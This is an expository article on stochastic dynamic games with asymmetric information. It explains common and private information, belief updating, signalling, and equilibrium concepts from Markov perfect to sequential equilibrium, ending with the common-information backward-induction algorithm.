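# Stochastic dynamic games with asymmetric information

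## The model and who sees what

A stochastic dynamic game with asymmetric information is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, called players, who act over time on a shared system while each knows things the others do not. The system changes partly by chance and partly in response to the players' actions. For example, two firms might set prices every month, each knowing its own costs but not the other's, while demand drifts under the influence of both firms' past prices. Economists study such games as models of oligopoly. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, mention two engineering applications: network security, where a defender cannot directly detect an attacker's actions, and communication networks, where each node makes its own local observations. Their worked example is a channel that several users share.

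### Origins

The dynamic part of the subject goes back to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). In Shapley's model, two players face one of finitely many states, and each chooses a move. The first player receives a reward from the second, and the state and the two moves determine the probabilities of the next state. Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley assumed that play eventually ends with probability 1. Hoffman and Karp dropped that assumption in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), and observed that when one player is a dummy, the game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of one person controlling a random system. Both players see the state in all of these games.

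John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III* (1967–68) studies games whose players are unsure of the payoffs, the available strategies, or what the others know. Harsanyi replaced such a game with one in which nature first draws the unknown parameters from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and each player then learns only part of the result. The replacement works when the players' differing beliefs could all have come from one such distribution, with each player conditioning on different information.

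At about the same time, between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied games that the same players repeat many times, in which a player who does not know the payoffs has to learn about them from the others' actions. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid for the work with gradual disarmament in mind, and it circulated as agency reports for decades before it was collected in a book. In the basic version, nature draws the state once and it stays fixed, whereas in the games treated here the state can change during play.

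### State, observations and payoffs

There are N players and periods t = 1, 2, …, T, where the last period T is the horizon. The state X(t) is the variable that, together with the players' current actions, fixes the probabilities of what happens next. Write A(t) = (A₁(t), …, A_N(t)) for the actions that the players choose at time t, and W(t) for a random disturbance, independent from one period to the next. Then

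X(t+1) = f(X(t), A(t), W(t)).

The function f may differ from period to period. The dynamics are Markov, meaning that given the current state and actions, the earlier history gives no further information about the next state.

*An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2023) adds observations in a form general enough to cover most of the literature. Before acting at time t, player i receives a private observation Yᵢ(t), and all players receive a common observation Z(t). Each is a function of the current state, the previous actions and independent noise, so either may be exact, noisy or uninformative. The common information C(t) consists of the common observations Z(1) to Z(t). Player i's private information Pᵢ(t) consists of that player's observations and past actions, excluding anything already in C(t).

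Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, point out that one can always split the data this way, since either part may be empty. If no player has private information, the game has symmetric information. All players know f, the observation functions, the payoff functions and the distributions of the noise, and know that the others know them too, but they do not know the realised values.

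In each period player i earns uᵢ(X(t), A(t)), and the player's total payoff is the sum of these earnings over the T periods. The player need not see the earnings during the game. If the player does see them, they count as part of the player's observations, because a payoff that depends on the state provides information about the state.

A behavioural strategy gᵢ gives the probability that player i takes each action, for every time t and every possible content of (C(t), Pᵢ(t)). The player randomises afresh at each decision. Under a mixed strategy, the player instead randomises once, before the game, over complete deterministic plans. The two are equivalent only if players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget an observation or their own past actions. Suppose a player must choose left or right twice and has forgotten the first choice by the time of the second. A mixed strategy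 can put probability one half on "left both times" and one half on "right both times", but a behavioural strategy cannot, because it randomises the two choices independently. Kuhn's theorem, as Foo and Schipper (2025) state it, is that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that reaches each point of the game with the same probability. The models here all assume perfect recall, so considering only behavioural strategies loses no generality.

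Let Jᵢ(g) be player i's expected total payoff when the players use the strategies g = (g₁, …, g_N). The profile g is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy ĝᵢ,

Jᵢ(g) ≥ Jᵢ(ĝᵢ, g₋ᵢ),

where g₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else. No player gains in expectation by deviating alone. When the players hold private information, the usual name is Bayes-Nash equilibrium. If the sets of states, observations and actions are all finite, at least one exists: there are finitely many deterministic plans, Nash's theorem then supplies an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and Kuhn's theorem turns it into behavioural ones. That settles existence and leaves open how anyone is to find the equilibrium. The inequality also compares strategies only as seen from the start of the game, and stricter concepts ask for good play at later points too.

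### One player and a hidden state

With a single player the hidden-state problem has a clean solution, and most of the methods for games try to recover as much of it as they can. The one-player model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The player keeps a belief b, a probability b(x) for each possible state x. After taking action a and observing y, the player updates it by Bayes' rule:

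b′(x′) = P(y | x′, a) · Σₓ P(x′ | x, a) b(x) ÷ P(y | a, b).

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief, the factor in front weights each new state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) give an example with four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Cell 3 is the goal and looks different from the others, which all look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west; a move into a wall leaves the player in place. At first the player thinks cells 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely. The player moves east and does not see the goal. Before taking that observation into account, cell 1 has probability (0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.067, because the player can be there only after a failed move, while cells 2 and 4 have 0.3 each and the goal has the remaining third. Ruling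 out the goal and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450 for cells 1 to 4. If the player moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The player is now fairly sure of being in cell 4 and of having started there, since any route to it from the west passes through the goal, which the player would have seen.

This belief is all that the player needs from the past. The expected payoff of an action today is an average over b. The chance of each observation tomorrow depends only on b and the action, and tomorrow's belief depends only on b, the action and that observation. The belief therefore behaves like a state that the player can see, and the player can solve the problem backward from the last period:

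V_t(b) = max over a of { Σₓ b(x) u(x, a) + Σ_y P(y | a, b) V_{t+1}(b′) },

where V_t(b) is the best expected payoff from time t onward and V_{T+1} is zero. A cruder summary would not do. A player who remembered only the most likely cell could not tell near-certainty from a guess, and so could not judge when it is worth spending a move on looking for a landmark.

Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, trace the result to a line of work that starts with Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. They stress that the belief does not depend on the player's strategy. The update formula contains the action a but not the rule that produced it, so a player who chose to go east holds the same belief afterwards as one who went east on a coin toss.

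### What a second player changes

Histories grow with time. Suppose that in each period player 2 receives one of two private observations and picks one of two actions. By period 10, player 2 could have any of 2¹⁹ = 524,288 private histories, and a deterministic rule for that period alone must specify an action for each one. In the one-player problem, the belief removes this difficulty because it is a list of probabilities over a fixed set of states, so it doesn't get longer as the history grows. The belief helps much less in a game, because player 1 has to predict player 2's action, which depends on player 2's private history. Player 1 therefore needs a belief about that history as well as the state, and the set of possible histories grows every period.

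The other difficulty arises only with more than one player. What a player infers from another player's action depends on the strategy they attribute to that player. Suppose a seller knows whether a product is good or bad, with even odds, and a buyer sees only whether the price is high or low. If the buyer sees a high price and thinks the seller charges it only for good products, the product is good with probability 1. If the buyer thinks the seller always charges a high price, the price carries no information and the probability stays at 1/2. If the buyer thinks the seller charges it for every good product and half of the bad ones, Bayes' rule gives 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. Game theorists call this passing of private information through actions signalling.

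Backward induction becomes circular here. Finding good strategies for period t requires knowing the beliefs that players will hold at t, but those beliefs depend on the strategies of earlier periods, which a backward calculation has not yet reached. For example, the seller's best pricing rule depends on what the buyer will infer, which itself depends on the pricing rule.

Ouyang and colleagues prove that part of the one-player result still holds. A player's belief, given everything that player has seen and done, depends on the other players' strategies but not on the player's own. A player who secretly deviates therefore still draws correct conclusions about the rest of the system, but the others may not, because they interpret the deviator's actions using the strategy they expected.

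### The main information structures

The severity of the circle depends on who sees what, and when. The common belief is useful for comparing cases. It is the probability distribution over the state and all players' private information, given only the common information. Anyone with the common information can compute it, even an outsider, provided they know the players' strategies when the belief depends on them. The table lists five structures that recur in the literature. The first follows Nayyar and colleagues, the third comes from the 2015 paper by Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, and the other three appear as special cases in their 2023 paper.

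| Structure | Common information at time t | Private information at time t | Does the common belief depend on past strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared after one step | All observations and actions up to t − 1 | Each player's current observation | No |
| Observations shared after d steps (d at least 2), actions public | All observations up to t − d, all actions up to t − 1 | Each player's own last d observations | In general, yes |
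| Own type seen privately, actions public | The public part of the state up to t; all actions, and public signals about the types, up to t − 1 | Each player's own types up to t | In general, yes |
| One informed and one uninformed player, actions public | Both players' actions up to t − 1 | The informed player has all states up to t, the uninformed player nothing | In general, yes |
| Hidden actions, no common observation | Nothing | Each player's own observations and own past actions | Yes |

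The circle appears when the sharing delay goes from one period to two. Under one-step sharing, the observation that prompted an action is public by the time the action is. The action then reveals nothing more, and the players can update the common belief much as a single player would. Under two-step sharing, everyone at time t knows the actions of t − 1, but the observations of t − 1 are still private. Each action is therefore a clue to an observation that the others have not seen, and they need to know the strategy behind the action to interpret it.

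A type, in the third row, is a private component of the state that its player observes exactly. In the 2015 model, each type depends on its own previous value, all players' actions and independent noise, so players can influence one another's types through their actions, but the types don't directly influence each other. The informed-and-uninformed case extends the arms-control model to a state that changes over time. In the hidden-actions case, players don't observe one another's actions. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues describe, each player's action sets one component of the next state, Xᵢ(t+1) = Aᵢ(t), and each player receives a private, noisy observation of the whole state.

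Delayed sharing fits the model if the state includes, besides X(t), a record of the observations and actions from each of the last d periods. This larger state is needed because the common observation may depend only on the current state and the latest actions, not on what a player saw d periods ago. Each period, the common observation reveals the oldest record and the others move down one place, so the dynamics are still Markov.

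### How general the model is

The same device, taken to its limit, covers every finite sequential game with perfect recall. Game theorists usually draw such a game as a tree, with a node for each point that play can reach and an information set for each group of nodes that the player on the move cannot tell apart. Tang and colleagues remark that a suitable choice of state and payoffs puts any tree of this kind into state form. The translation is mechanical when the player on the move always knows how many moves have come before. The state is the current node, which is trivially Markov because it identifies the complete record of play so far. The player whose turn it is has a choice of actions, and the others have a single idle action. The disturbance W(t) represents the chance moves. Each player's observations contain what that player learns in the tree, and payoffs are zero until the end,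 when the players receive the amounts written at the final node. Idle periods make the shorter branches as long as the longest. Perfect recall is necessary because information in the state model only accumulates, so the model cannot represent a player who forgets.

Translating a game tree into state form helps when the state X(t) is small compared with the history that led to it, and when the players' private information also has a short summary. A firm's current cost and the number of messages waiting at a transmitter are examples of small states. If the state records the whole history of play, the translation does not make the game easier, because the state has as many possible values as the tree has nodes and a belief over them is no shorter than the history it was meant to replace.

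## Beliefs, signalling and the definitions of equilibrium

### When everyone sees the state

If all players see the state and one another's past actions, the usual solution concept is Markov perfect equilibrium. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defines it as a subgame perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies. Strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. A player using a Markov strategy chooses each action based only on the current state.

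Subgame perfection rules out empty threats. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent can start a price war, in which each firm loses 1, or share the market, in which case each earns 1. "Stay out" and "fight any entrant" form a Nash equilibrium, because the incumbent never has to carry out the threat. But once the other firm has entered, the incumbent loses 1 by fighting and earns 1 by sharing. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the firm enters and the incumbent shares the market.

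With finitely many periods, backward induction finds a Markov perfect equilibrium. Let V_{i,t}(x) be player i's equilibrium payoff from time t onward in state x, with V_{i,T+1} equal to zero. In each state the players face a one-period game in which the actions a = (a₁, …, a_N) pay player i

uᵢ(x, a) + Σ_{x′} P(x′ | x, a) V_{i,t+1}(x′).

A Nash equilibrium of this game gives the strategies for time t, and its payoffs are the values V_{i,t}(x). If the players have finitely many actions, each of these games has a Nash equilibrium, so a Markov perfect equilibrium exists. The calculation handles each state once per period, however many histories lead to it.

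The state here comes with the model, but Maskin and Tirole also show how to derive it from the payoffs alone. They sort histories into groups such that, if the other players respond only to the group, each player faces the same decision problem after every history in it. The coarsest such grouping is the state. For a broad class of games they give a direct test. Histories h and h′ belong together if they leave the same actions available and, for each player i, there are a number α > 0 and a function β with

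uᵢ(h′, f) = α uᵢ(h, f) + β(a₋ᵢ)

for every future course of play f, where a₋ᵢ denotes the other players' current actions. Neither the scaling nor the added amount changes player i's ranking of the available choices. The added amount may not depend on the others' later actions, because they may choose those in response to what player i does now.

The restriction to Markov strategies excludes many equilibria, including those in which players punish one another for past actions that no longer affect payoffs. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris partly defend the restriction by showing that, in the games they study, all purifiable equilibria are Markov if at most one player is long-lived. An equilibrium is purifiable if it approximately survives when each player's payoffs receive small private shocks.

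Ariel Rubinstein objected to Markov strategies using a bargaining example. Suppose a bargainer's Markov strategy is to demand 50 percent, but the bargainer has demanded 60 percent for 17 periods. The opponent must still expect a demand of 50 percent next time, which is odd if people learn from experience. Maskin and Tirole reply that an opponent who learns from such behaviour must be unsure of something about the bargainer, such as the bargainer's preferences. The game then has incomplete information and needs a different equilibrium concept, in which players update their beliefs from others' actions.

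### What breaks when players do not see the state

A player cannot base an action on a state they do not see. Subgame perfection also rules out few Nash equilibria, because a subgame must start at a point that all players know they have reached. If players hold private information from the beginning, there may be no such point after the start. The whole game is then the only subgame, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, reserve subgame perfect and Markov perfect equilibrium for games in which players share the same beliefs and those beliefs do not depend on strategies.

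A stopping game shows why a visible physical state is not enough. In *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight*, De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski (2026) study a game in which two players watch a point X move randomly between 0 and 1. Either player may stop the game, which otherwise ends when X reaches 0 or 1. One player pays the other an amount that rises with X, and each would rather let the opponent stop first. Only the paying player knows in advance which end X will reach. Before inferring anything from the opponent's behaviour, the receiving player believes that X will reach 1 with probability equal to its current value.

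In equilibrium, a paying player who knows that X will reach 0 never stops early, while one who knows that it will reach 1 sometimes does. If ξ is the probability that the second kind of player would have stopped by now, the receiving player's belief in the top end is

p = (1 − ξ)X ÷ [(1 − ξ)X + (1 − X)].

With X = 0.5 and ξ = 0.5, this gives 1/3 instead of 1/2. The absence of a stop is bad news for the receiving player, who then stops sooner, as the paying player wants. Two moments with the same X can therefore require different actions, so a Markov strategy has to depend on the pair (X, p). The value of p depends on the strategy that produces ξ.

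### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium specifies beliefs as well as strategies. At time t, player i knows hᵢ, a possible value of (C(t), Pᵢ(t)). A belief system μ gives, for each player, time and hᵢ, a probability distribution μᵢ(hᵢ) over the state and the other players' private information. An assessment is a strategy profile g together with a belief system μ.

Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information*, interpret g as the players' shared prediction of how each of them will play. It is only a prediction because each player chooses a strategy privately. It has to cover every hᵢ, even those that cannot occur under g, because a player considering a deviation needs to know how the others would respond. A team with a common goal does not need this, because its members agree on a plan in advance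 and none of them gains by secretly deviating from it.

An assessment is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if it satisfies sequential rationality and consistency. Sequential rationality means that for every player i, time t and hᵢ, the strategy gᵢ from time t onward maximises

E[ Σ_{τ=t}^{T} uᵢ(X(τ), A(τ)) | hᵢ ].

In this expectation, the state and the others' private information are distributed according to μᵢ(hᵢ), and the others play g₋ᵢ from t onward. Bayes-Nash equilibrium imposes this condition only at t = 1.

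Consistency ties the beliefs to the strategies. Suppose player i knows hᵢ at time t, takes action aᵢ and then observes o, which makes the player's information at t + 1 equal to hᵢ′ = (hᵢ, aᵢ, o). Let x′ be a possible new state and p′ a possible content of the others' private information at t + 1. Then

μᵢ(hᵢ′)(x′, p′) = P(x′, p′, o | hᵢ, aᵢ) ÷ P(o | hᵢ, aᵢ)

whenever the denominator is positive. The probabilities on the right come from the belief μᵢ(hᵢ), the dynamics and the others' strategies g₋ᵢ. A player's own deviation therefore never prevents that player from applying the formula.

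The formula also applies after player i observes something that g₋ᵢ made impossible. The player has to form a new belief about what the others know and have done, but from then on updates it by Bayes' rule for as long as events fit g. Tavafoghi and colleagues point out that this surprise changes the prediction only for the others' past actions. Player i still expects them to follow g in future, because g is optimal for them after every history.

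### Events of probability zero

Bayes' rule cannot determine a belief after an event with zero probability, because applying it would mean dividing zero by zero. In the earlier example, an informed seller faces a buyer who sees only the price and initially gives even odds that the product is good. A good product is worth 10 to the buyer and a bad one 2, the price can be 7 or 1, and production costs nothing. In one candidate equilibrium, the seller always charges 1 and the buyer accepts. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on what the buyer would do at a price of 7, which the seller never charges.

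If q is the buyer's probability that a product offered at 7 is good, the product is worth 2 + 8q on average, and the buyer gains by accepting if q is above 5/8. With q = 1/2, the buyer refuses, and the seller does best to charge 1. With q = 3/4, the buyer accepts, so the seller switches to 7 and charging 1 is no longer an equilibrium. The usual definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium for a game with one sender and one receiver, which *Deception by Design* (2015) applies to network defence, lets the receiver hold any belief after a message of probability zero. The low-price outcome meets this definition because the seller never charges 7 in it, so the buyer can hold the belief q = 1/2.

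In a dynamic system, some beliefs are inconsistent with how the state evolves. Suppose player 2 owns a machine that is initially equally likely to be working or broken. Player 1 sees only whether player 2 repairs it. After a repair, the machine always works in the next period. Without one, a broken machine stays broken and a working machine breaks with probability 0.1. Player 1 expects player 2 never to repair the machine, and then sees a repair. Player 1 can reasonably be unsure whether the machine was broken before the repair, but must believe that it works after the repair. A game tree excludes impossible beliefs automatically, because each information set contains only points that play can reach. In the state-space model, a belief is a distribution over all combinations of states, so the definition of equilibrium has to exclude the impossible ones explicitly.

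Ouyang and colleagues do this with the signalling-free belief. It takes account of what the players did but draws no inference from why they did it, as if they had chosen their actions blindly. In their model, where types are private and actions public, player i has seen the public observations y(1), …, y(t−1) and the player's own types xᵢ(1), …, xᵢ(t). The signalling-free belief about the whole sequence of states x(1), …, x(t) is

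μ̂ᵢ(hᵢ)(x(1), …, x(t)) = P( x(1), …, x(t) | y(1), …, y(t−1), xᵢ(1), …, xᵢ(t) ),

with all past actions fixed at the values that player i observed. No strategy appears in it. If μ̂ᵢ gives a sequence of states probability zero, then no strategies could have produced that sequence together with what player i has seen. The second part of consistency therefore requires that, after an event of probability zero, μᵢ gives probability zero to every sequence that μ̂ᵢ does.

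For the repaired machine, the signalling-free belief gives probability 1/2 to "working, then working", 1/2 to "broken, then working", and zero to the two sequences that end in "broken". Player 1 may divide the probability between the two possible sequences in any way, for instance by giving probability 1 to "broken, then working". Player 1 may always keep the signalling-free belief.

When actions carry information, the signalling-free belief can be far from the correct one. Suppose player 1 knows that player 2 repairs the machine exactly when it is broken, and player 1 sees no repair. The machine must have been working, so it works now with probability 0.9. The signalling-free belief is calculated without using the absence of a repair as evidence, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. In games where no strategy makes actions informative in this way, the signalling-free belief is the only consistent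 one, so we only need to check sequential rationality.

Some models avoid the problem of impossible states. Tavafoghi and colleagues assume enough noise that every state and every private observation has positive probability whatever the players do, so the restriction on impossible states has no effect. In the stopping game of De Angelis and colleagues, any deviation the opponent could see ends the game, so nobody has to act after one.

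### Sequential equilibrium and the concepts in between

In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) proposed a stricter concept that treats surprises as the result of small mistakes. If every player chooses every action with positive probability at every history under strategies g⁽ⁿ⁾, then everything physically possible has positive probability, and Bayes' rule gives a complete belief system μ⁽ⁿ⁾. An assessment (g, μ) is a sequential equilibrium if it is sequentially rational and there is a sequence of such strategies with g⁽ⁿ⁾ → g and μ⁽ⁿ⁾ → μ. Physically impossible states have probability zero under every μ⁽ⁿ⁾ and hence under μ.

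Tang and colleagues give an equivalent definition that replaces beliefs with payoffs. Let Qᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾(hᵢ, aᵢ) be player i's expected payoff from now on if player i takes action aᵢ with information hᵢ and everyone then plays g⁽ⁿ⁾. If these payoffs converge to Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), sequential rationality requires gᵢ to put positive probability only on actions that maximise Qᵢ(hᵢ, ·). This definition uses one number per action instead of a distribution over everything the other players might know.

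In the pricing example, sequential equilibrium excludes nothing. If the owner of a bad product charges 7 by mistake three times as often as the owner of a good one, then q = 1/4 however rare the mistakes are, and the opposite ratio gives q = 3/4. Sequential equilibrium makes a difference when two players might have deviated. *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) gives an example with three firms, A, B and C. Each firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and a firm that stays out earns 0. A and B choose simultaneously, and C sees B's choice but not A's. Suppose that all three invest in equilibrium, but C sees B stay out. If A errs with probability ε, independently of B, then C believes that A invested with probability 1 − ε, which tends to 1 as ε tends to 0. C should then invest and earn 1/2. But C might suspect that a shock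 hit both A and B, and if it thinks A more likely than not stayed out too, it does better to stay out.

Merotto and Wolitzky see no clear reason to insist that mistakes are independent. Their concept requires Bayes' rule after every event of positive probability, whether or not earlier play followed the equilibrium, and otherwise allows any belief that the players share. They also give a form that is easier to check, in which each point x of the game tree gets a rank r(x), measuring how surprising it is, and a positive number p(x). Within an information set, the belief in x is proportional to p(x)ε^{r(x)} as ε goes to zero, so only the points of lowest rank count. Sequential equilibrium makes "both A and B stayed out" more surprising than "only B stayed out", but the new concept also lets them have the same rank, with any odds between them.

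Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, also found that the beliefs in a sequential equilibrium need not fit any single conjecture about the opponents' strategies, although Kreps and Wilson had claimed that they do. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium is the most permissive version. It applies Bayes' rule only to histories that can occur under g and leaves all other beliefs unrestricted. Merotto and Wolitzky note that it adds little to Nash equilibrium and does not even guarantee subgame perfection. Several definitions lie between these two, including one that Giacomo Bonanno based on the logical theory of belief revision. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) compute equilibria under his definition. Every finite game with perfect recall has a sequential equilibrium, and therefore an equilibrium under each weaker concept. The choice between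 concepts becomes important again when players discard part of their information.

### When actions signal

Whether actions pass on private information depends on who has a use for it. Ouyang and colleagues call a variable payoff-relevant to a player if that player's expected payoff from now on depends directly on it when all other variables are held fixed. They distinguish four cases.

A player's private information may affect its own current and future payoffs without directly affecting anyone else's. Suppose two firms set prices every month and each knows only its own cost. The second firm's profit depends on the first firm's price but not on the first firm's cost. A low price this month still suggests that the first firm has a low cost, and so will set a low price next month. The second firm will use that information, so signalling occurs even if the first firm set its price only to maximize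 this month's profit.

In other games the information does not matter to its holder at the time of acting but matters to the others later. The holder then signals only if it gains from the others' response. The standard example is cheap talk, in which an informed player sends a message that does not directly affect payoffs and another player then acts. Suppose one of two roads has a toll, and an adviser knows which road is clear. If the adviser wants the traveller to arrive quickly, then in one equilibrium the adviser names the clear road and the traveller takes it. In another, the adviser names a road at random and the traveller ignores the message. If the adviser always wants the traveller to use the toll road, the message does not affect the traveller's choice in any equilibrium.

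When the information matters both to the holder now and to the others later, signalling may again occur or not. Michael Spence's model of education, which Vasal and colleagues count among the first to demonstrate signalling, is an example, because ability affects a worker's cost of education and later the employer's profit. Suppose that able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others 1, that both kinds are equally likely, and that the employer pays a wage equal to the worker's expected worth. A course teaches nothing useful and costs an able worker 0.75 and a less able one 1.5. In one equilibrium, only able workers take the course. Taking it leaves an able worker with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and would leave a less able one with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while anyone who skips it earns 1. In another equilibrium, the employer would draw no conclusion from the course, so nobody takes it and everyone earns 1.5.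 No signalling occurs in this second equilibrium, and both kinds of worker are better off than in the first. In a team, by contrast, members often gain by signalling, because they share the benefit of one another's better decisions.

Finally, the information may not matter to any player after the current period. Suppose firms draw a new set-up cost every period, independently of the past. A firm's decision to enter may reveal its current cost, but that cost does not affect later periods, so no signalling occurs. Ouyang and colleagues also put the strategy-independent models of Nayyar and colleagues in this class. Players can still react to irrelevant events if they expect others to do so, as when players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma punish one another after a bad public signal. This can create additional equilibria, but Ouyang and colleagues do not call it signalling, because the events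 coordinate behaviour without conveying private information.

### The circle of strategies and beliefs

When actions signal, beliefs must be computed from strategies (consistency) and strategies from beliefs (sequential rationality), so neither can be derived first. The pricing example illustrates this. Suppose the owner of a good product always charges 7 and the owner of a bad one charges 7 with probability m. By Bayes' rule, a product offered at 7 is good with probability q = 1/(1 + m).

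The strategies and the belief have to be found together, as a fixed point. If m = 0, then q = 1, the buyer accepts a price of 7, and the owner of a bad product wants to charge 7 as well, which moves m to 1. If m = 1, then q = 1/2, the buyer refuses a price of 7, and the owner of a bad product prefers to charge 1, which brings m back to 0. Repeating the calculation therefore cycles forever. The strategies and the belief are consistent only at m = 3/5, where q = 5/8 and the buyer is indifferent at a price of 7. The buyer must then accept with probability 1/7, so that a price of 7 earns the seller 7 × 1/7 = 1 on average, the same as charging 1.

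In a game with many periods, the fixed points are linked because each period's strategies affect beliefs in all later periods. Vasal and colleagues describe finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as a single fixed-point problem over the strategies and beliefs of the entire horizon, and they knew of no general algorithm that splits it into separate periods. Methods that work period by period either apply only to games where beliefs do not depend on strategies, or solve for one period's strategies and belief update together, for every common belief the players might hold at the start of that period.

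## Backward induction when beliefs do not depend on strategies

In some games, the common belief is the same whatever strategies the players have used, so strategies and beliefs are not circularly dependent. The players can compute beliefs without knowing the strategies, and then find the strategies by working backward in time. Nayyar and colleagues built a general method on this observation. It starts by replacing the game with one in which nobody has private information.

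### Players who see only the common information

Suppose each player i delegates decisions to a fictitious player i, who sees only the common information C(t), not the private information Pᵢ(t). Fictitious player i chooses a prescription γᵢ, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible value of Pᵢ(t), so that the action can still depend on private information. The real player then applies the rule to the actual value of Pᵢ(t). In the pricing example, one prescription is "charge 7 for a good product and 1 for a bad one". Two qualities and two prices allow four deterministic prescriptions. Ten possible private observations with the same two prices would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

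This change affects only how strategies are described. A strategy gᵢ in the original game gives an action for every pair (c, p) of common and private information. Fixing c leaves a function of p alone, which is a prescription. Conversely, a plan that assigns a prescription to every c gives an action for every pair. Both descriptions lead to the same actions and therefore the same expected payoffs. If a fictitious player could gain by deviating, the real player could gain by the matching deviation, and vice versa, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

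The new game has symmetric information because all fictitious players know exactly C(t), but they do not see one another's prescriptions. The idea comes from the control of teams, whose members share one goal. *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2011) uses a single coordinator who sees the shared data and picks the rules for every member.

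### The two assumptions

Nayyar and colleagues write the method for two players, though it extends to more. They first assume that information evolves in a regular way. Let Z(t+1) be what the players add to the common information between t and t+1. Then

Z(t+1) = ζ(P₁(t), P₂(t), A₁(t), A₂(t), Y₁(t+1), Y₂(t+1)),

Pᵢ(t+1) = ξᵢ(Pᵢ(t), Aᵢ(t), Yᵢ(t+1)),

where the functions ζ and ξᵢ are fixed in advance. Common information never shrinks. Private information can, because an observation leaves Pᵢ when it becomes public.

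Under this assumption, the common belief π(t) follows the rule

π(t+1) = F(π(t), γ₁(t), γ₂(t), z(t+1)).

The function F adds up terms of the form

π(x, p₁, p₂) · γ₁(a₁ | p₁) · γ₂(a₂ | p₂) · P(x′ | x, a₁, a₂) · P(y₁′, y₂′ | x′)

over all combinations that fit the new public data z(t+1), and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. Here γᵢ(aᵢ | pᵢ) is the probability that the prescription gives to action aᵢ when the private information is pᵢ. Past strategies can affect the new belief only through these two factors and through π(t).

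The more restrictive assumption is that they have no effect at all. Take any common information c and any two strategy profiles that can lead to it. Strategy independence of beliefs means that the distribution of the state and the private information given c is the same under both. The update then simplifies to

π(t+1) = F(π(t), z(t+1)).

The belief once the players have reached c must not depend on their strategies, but strategies may still change how likely the players are to reach c. Sun and Nayyar (2025) stress this second point in *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems*, where a designer steers the players with private messages.

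Strategy independence also determines what players believe after many events that have probability zero in equilibrium. If the equilibrium strategies never lead to c but some other strategies do, the players can use any of those other strategies to compute their belief, because they all give the same one.

### The common belief as a state

Suppose fictitious player 1 chooses prescriptions based only on π(t). Then fictitious player 2's expected payoff this period and the probabilities of z(t+1), and therefore of the next belief, depend only on π(t) and player 2's own prescription. Player 2 thus faces a Markov decision process with state π(t), and can ignore the rest of the public history without lowering its total expected payoff.

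The common belief π(t) can therefore serve as the state, as the visible state does in a Markov perfect equilibrium. The fictitious players' strategies form such an equilibrium if they depend only on π(t) and are a Nash equilibrium after every possible public history. Nayyar and colleagues call the matching strategies in the original game a common information based Markov perfect equilibrium. Under these strategies, each real player chooses an action from π(t) and their private information Pᵢ(t).

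### The algorithm

The calculation runs backward over time and, within each period, over every belief the players could hold.

1. In the last period T, take each possible belief π and solve the following one-period Bayesian game. Nature draws (x, p₁, p₂) from π, player i learns pᵢ and chooses aᵢ, and player i earns uᵢ(x, a). Record the equilibrium prescriptions and each player's expected payoff V_{i,T}(π).
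2. In period t, solve the same kind of game for each π, but with the payoff uᵢ(X(t), A(t)) + V_{i,t+1}(F(π, Z(t+1))). The added term is the value of continuing from the next belief. In equilibrium, for every pᵢ, the prescription γᵢ uses only actions that maximise the expectation of this payoff given pᵢ. Record the prescriptions and the values V_{i,t}(π).
3. Continue back to period 1.

To play the equilibrium, the players start from the initial belief, update it with each new z, look up the prescriptions recorded for the updated belief, and apply them to their private information.

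Step 2 relies on strategy independence. A player who knows pᵢ can compare actions one at a time, because an action affects the next belief only through the public data it helps to produce. If F depended directly on the prescriptions, the next belief would also depend on what the player would have done with different private information, and the stage game would no longer be an ordinary Bayesian game.

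If the sets of states, observations and actions are finite and the players may randomise, every stage game has an equilibrium. The algorithm therefore always succeeds, and every finite game that meets the two assumptions has a common information based Markov perfect equilibrium in behavioural strategies, though not necessarily in deterministic ones.

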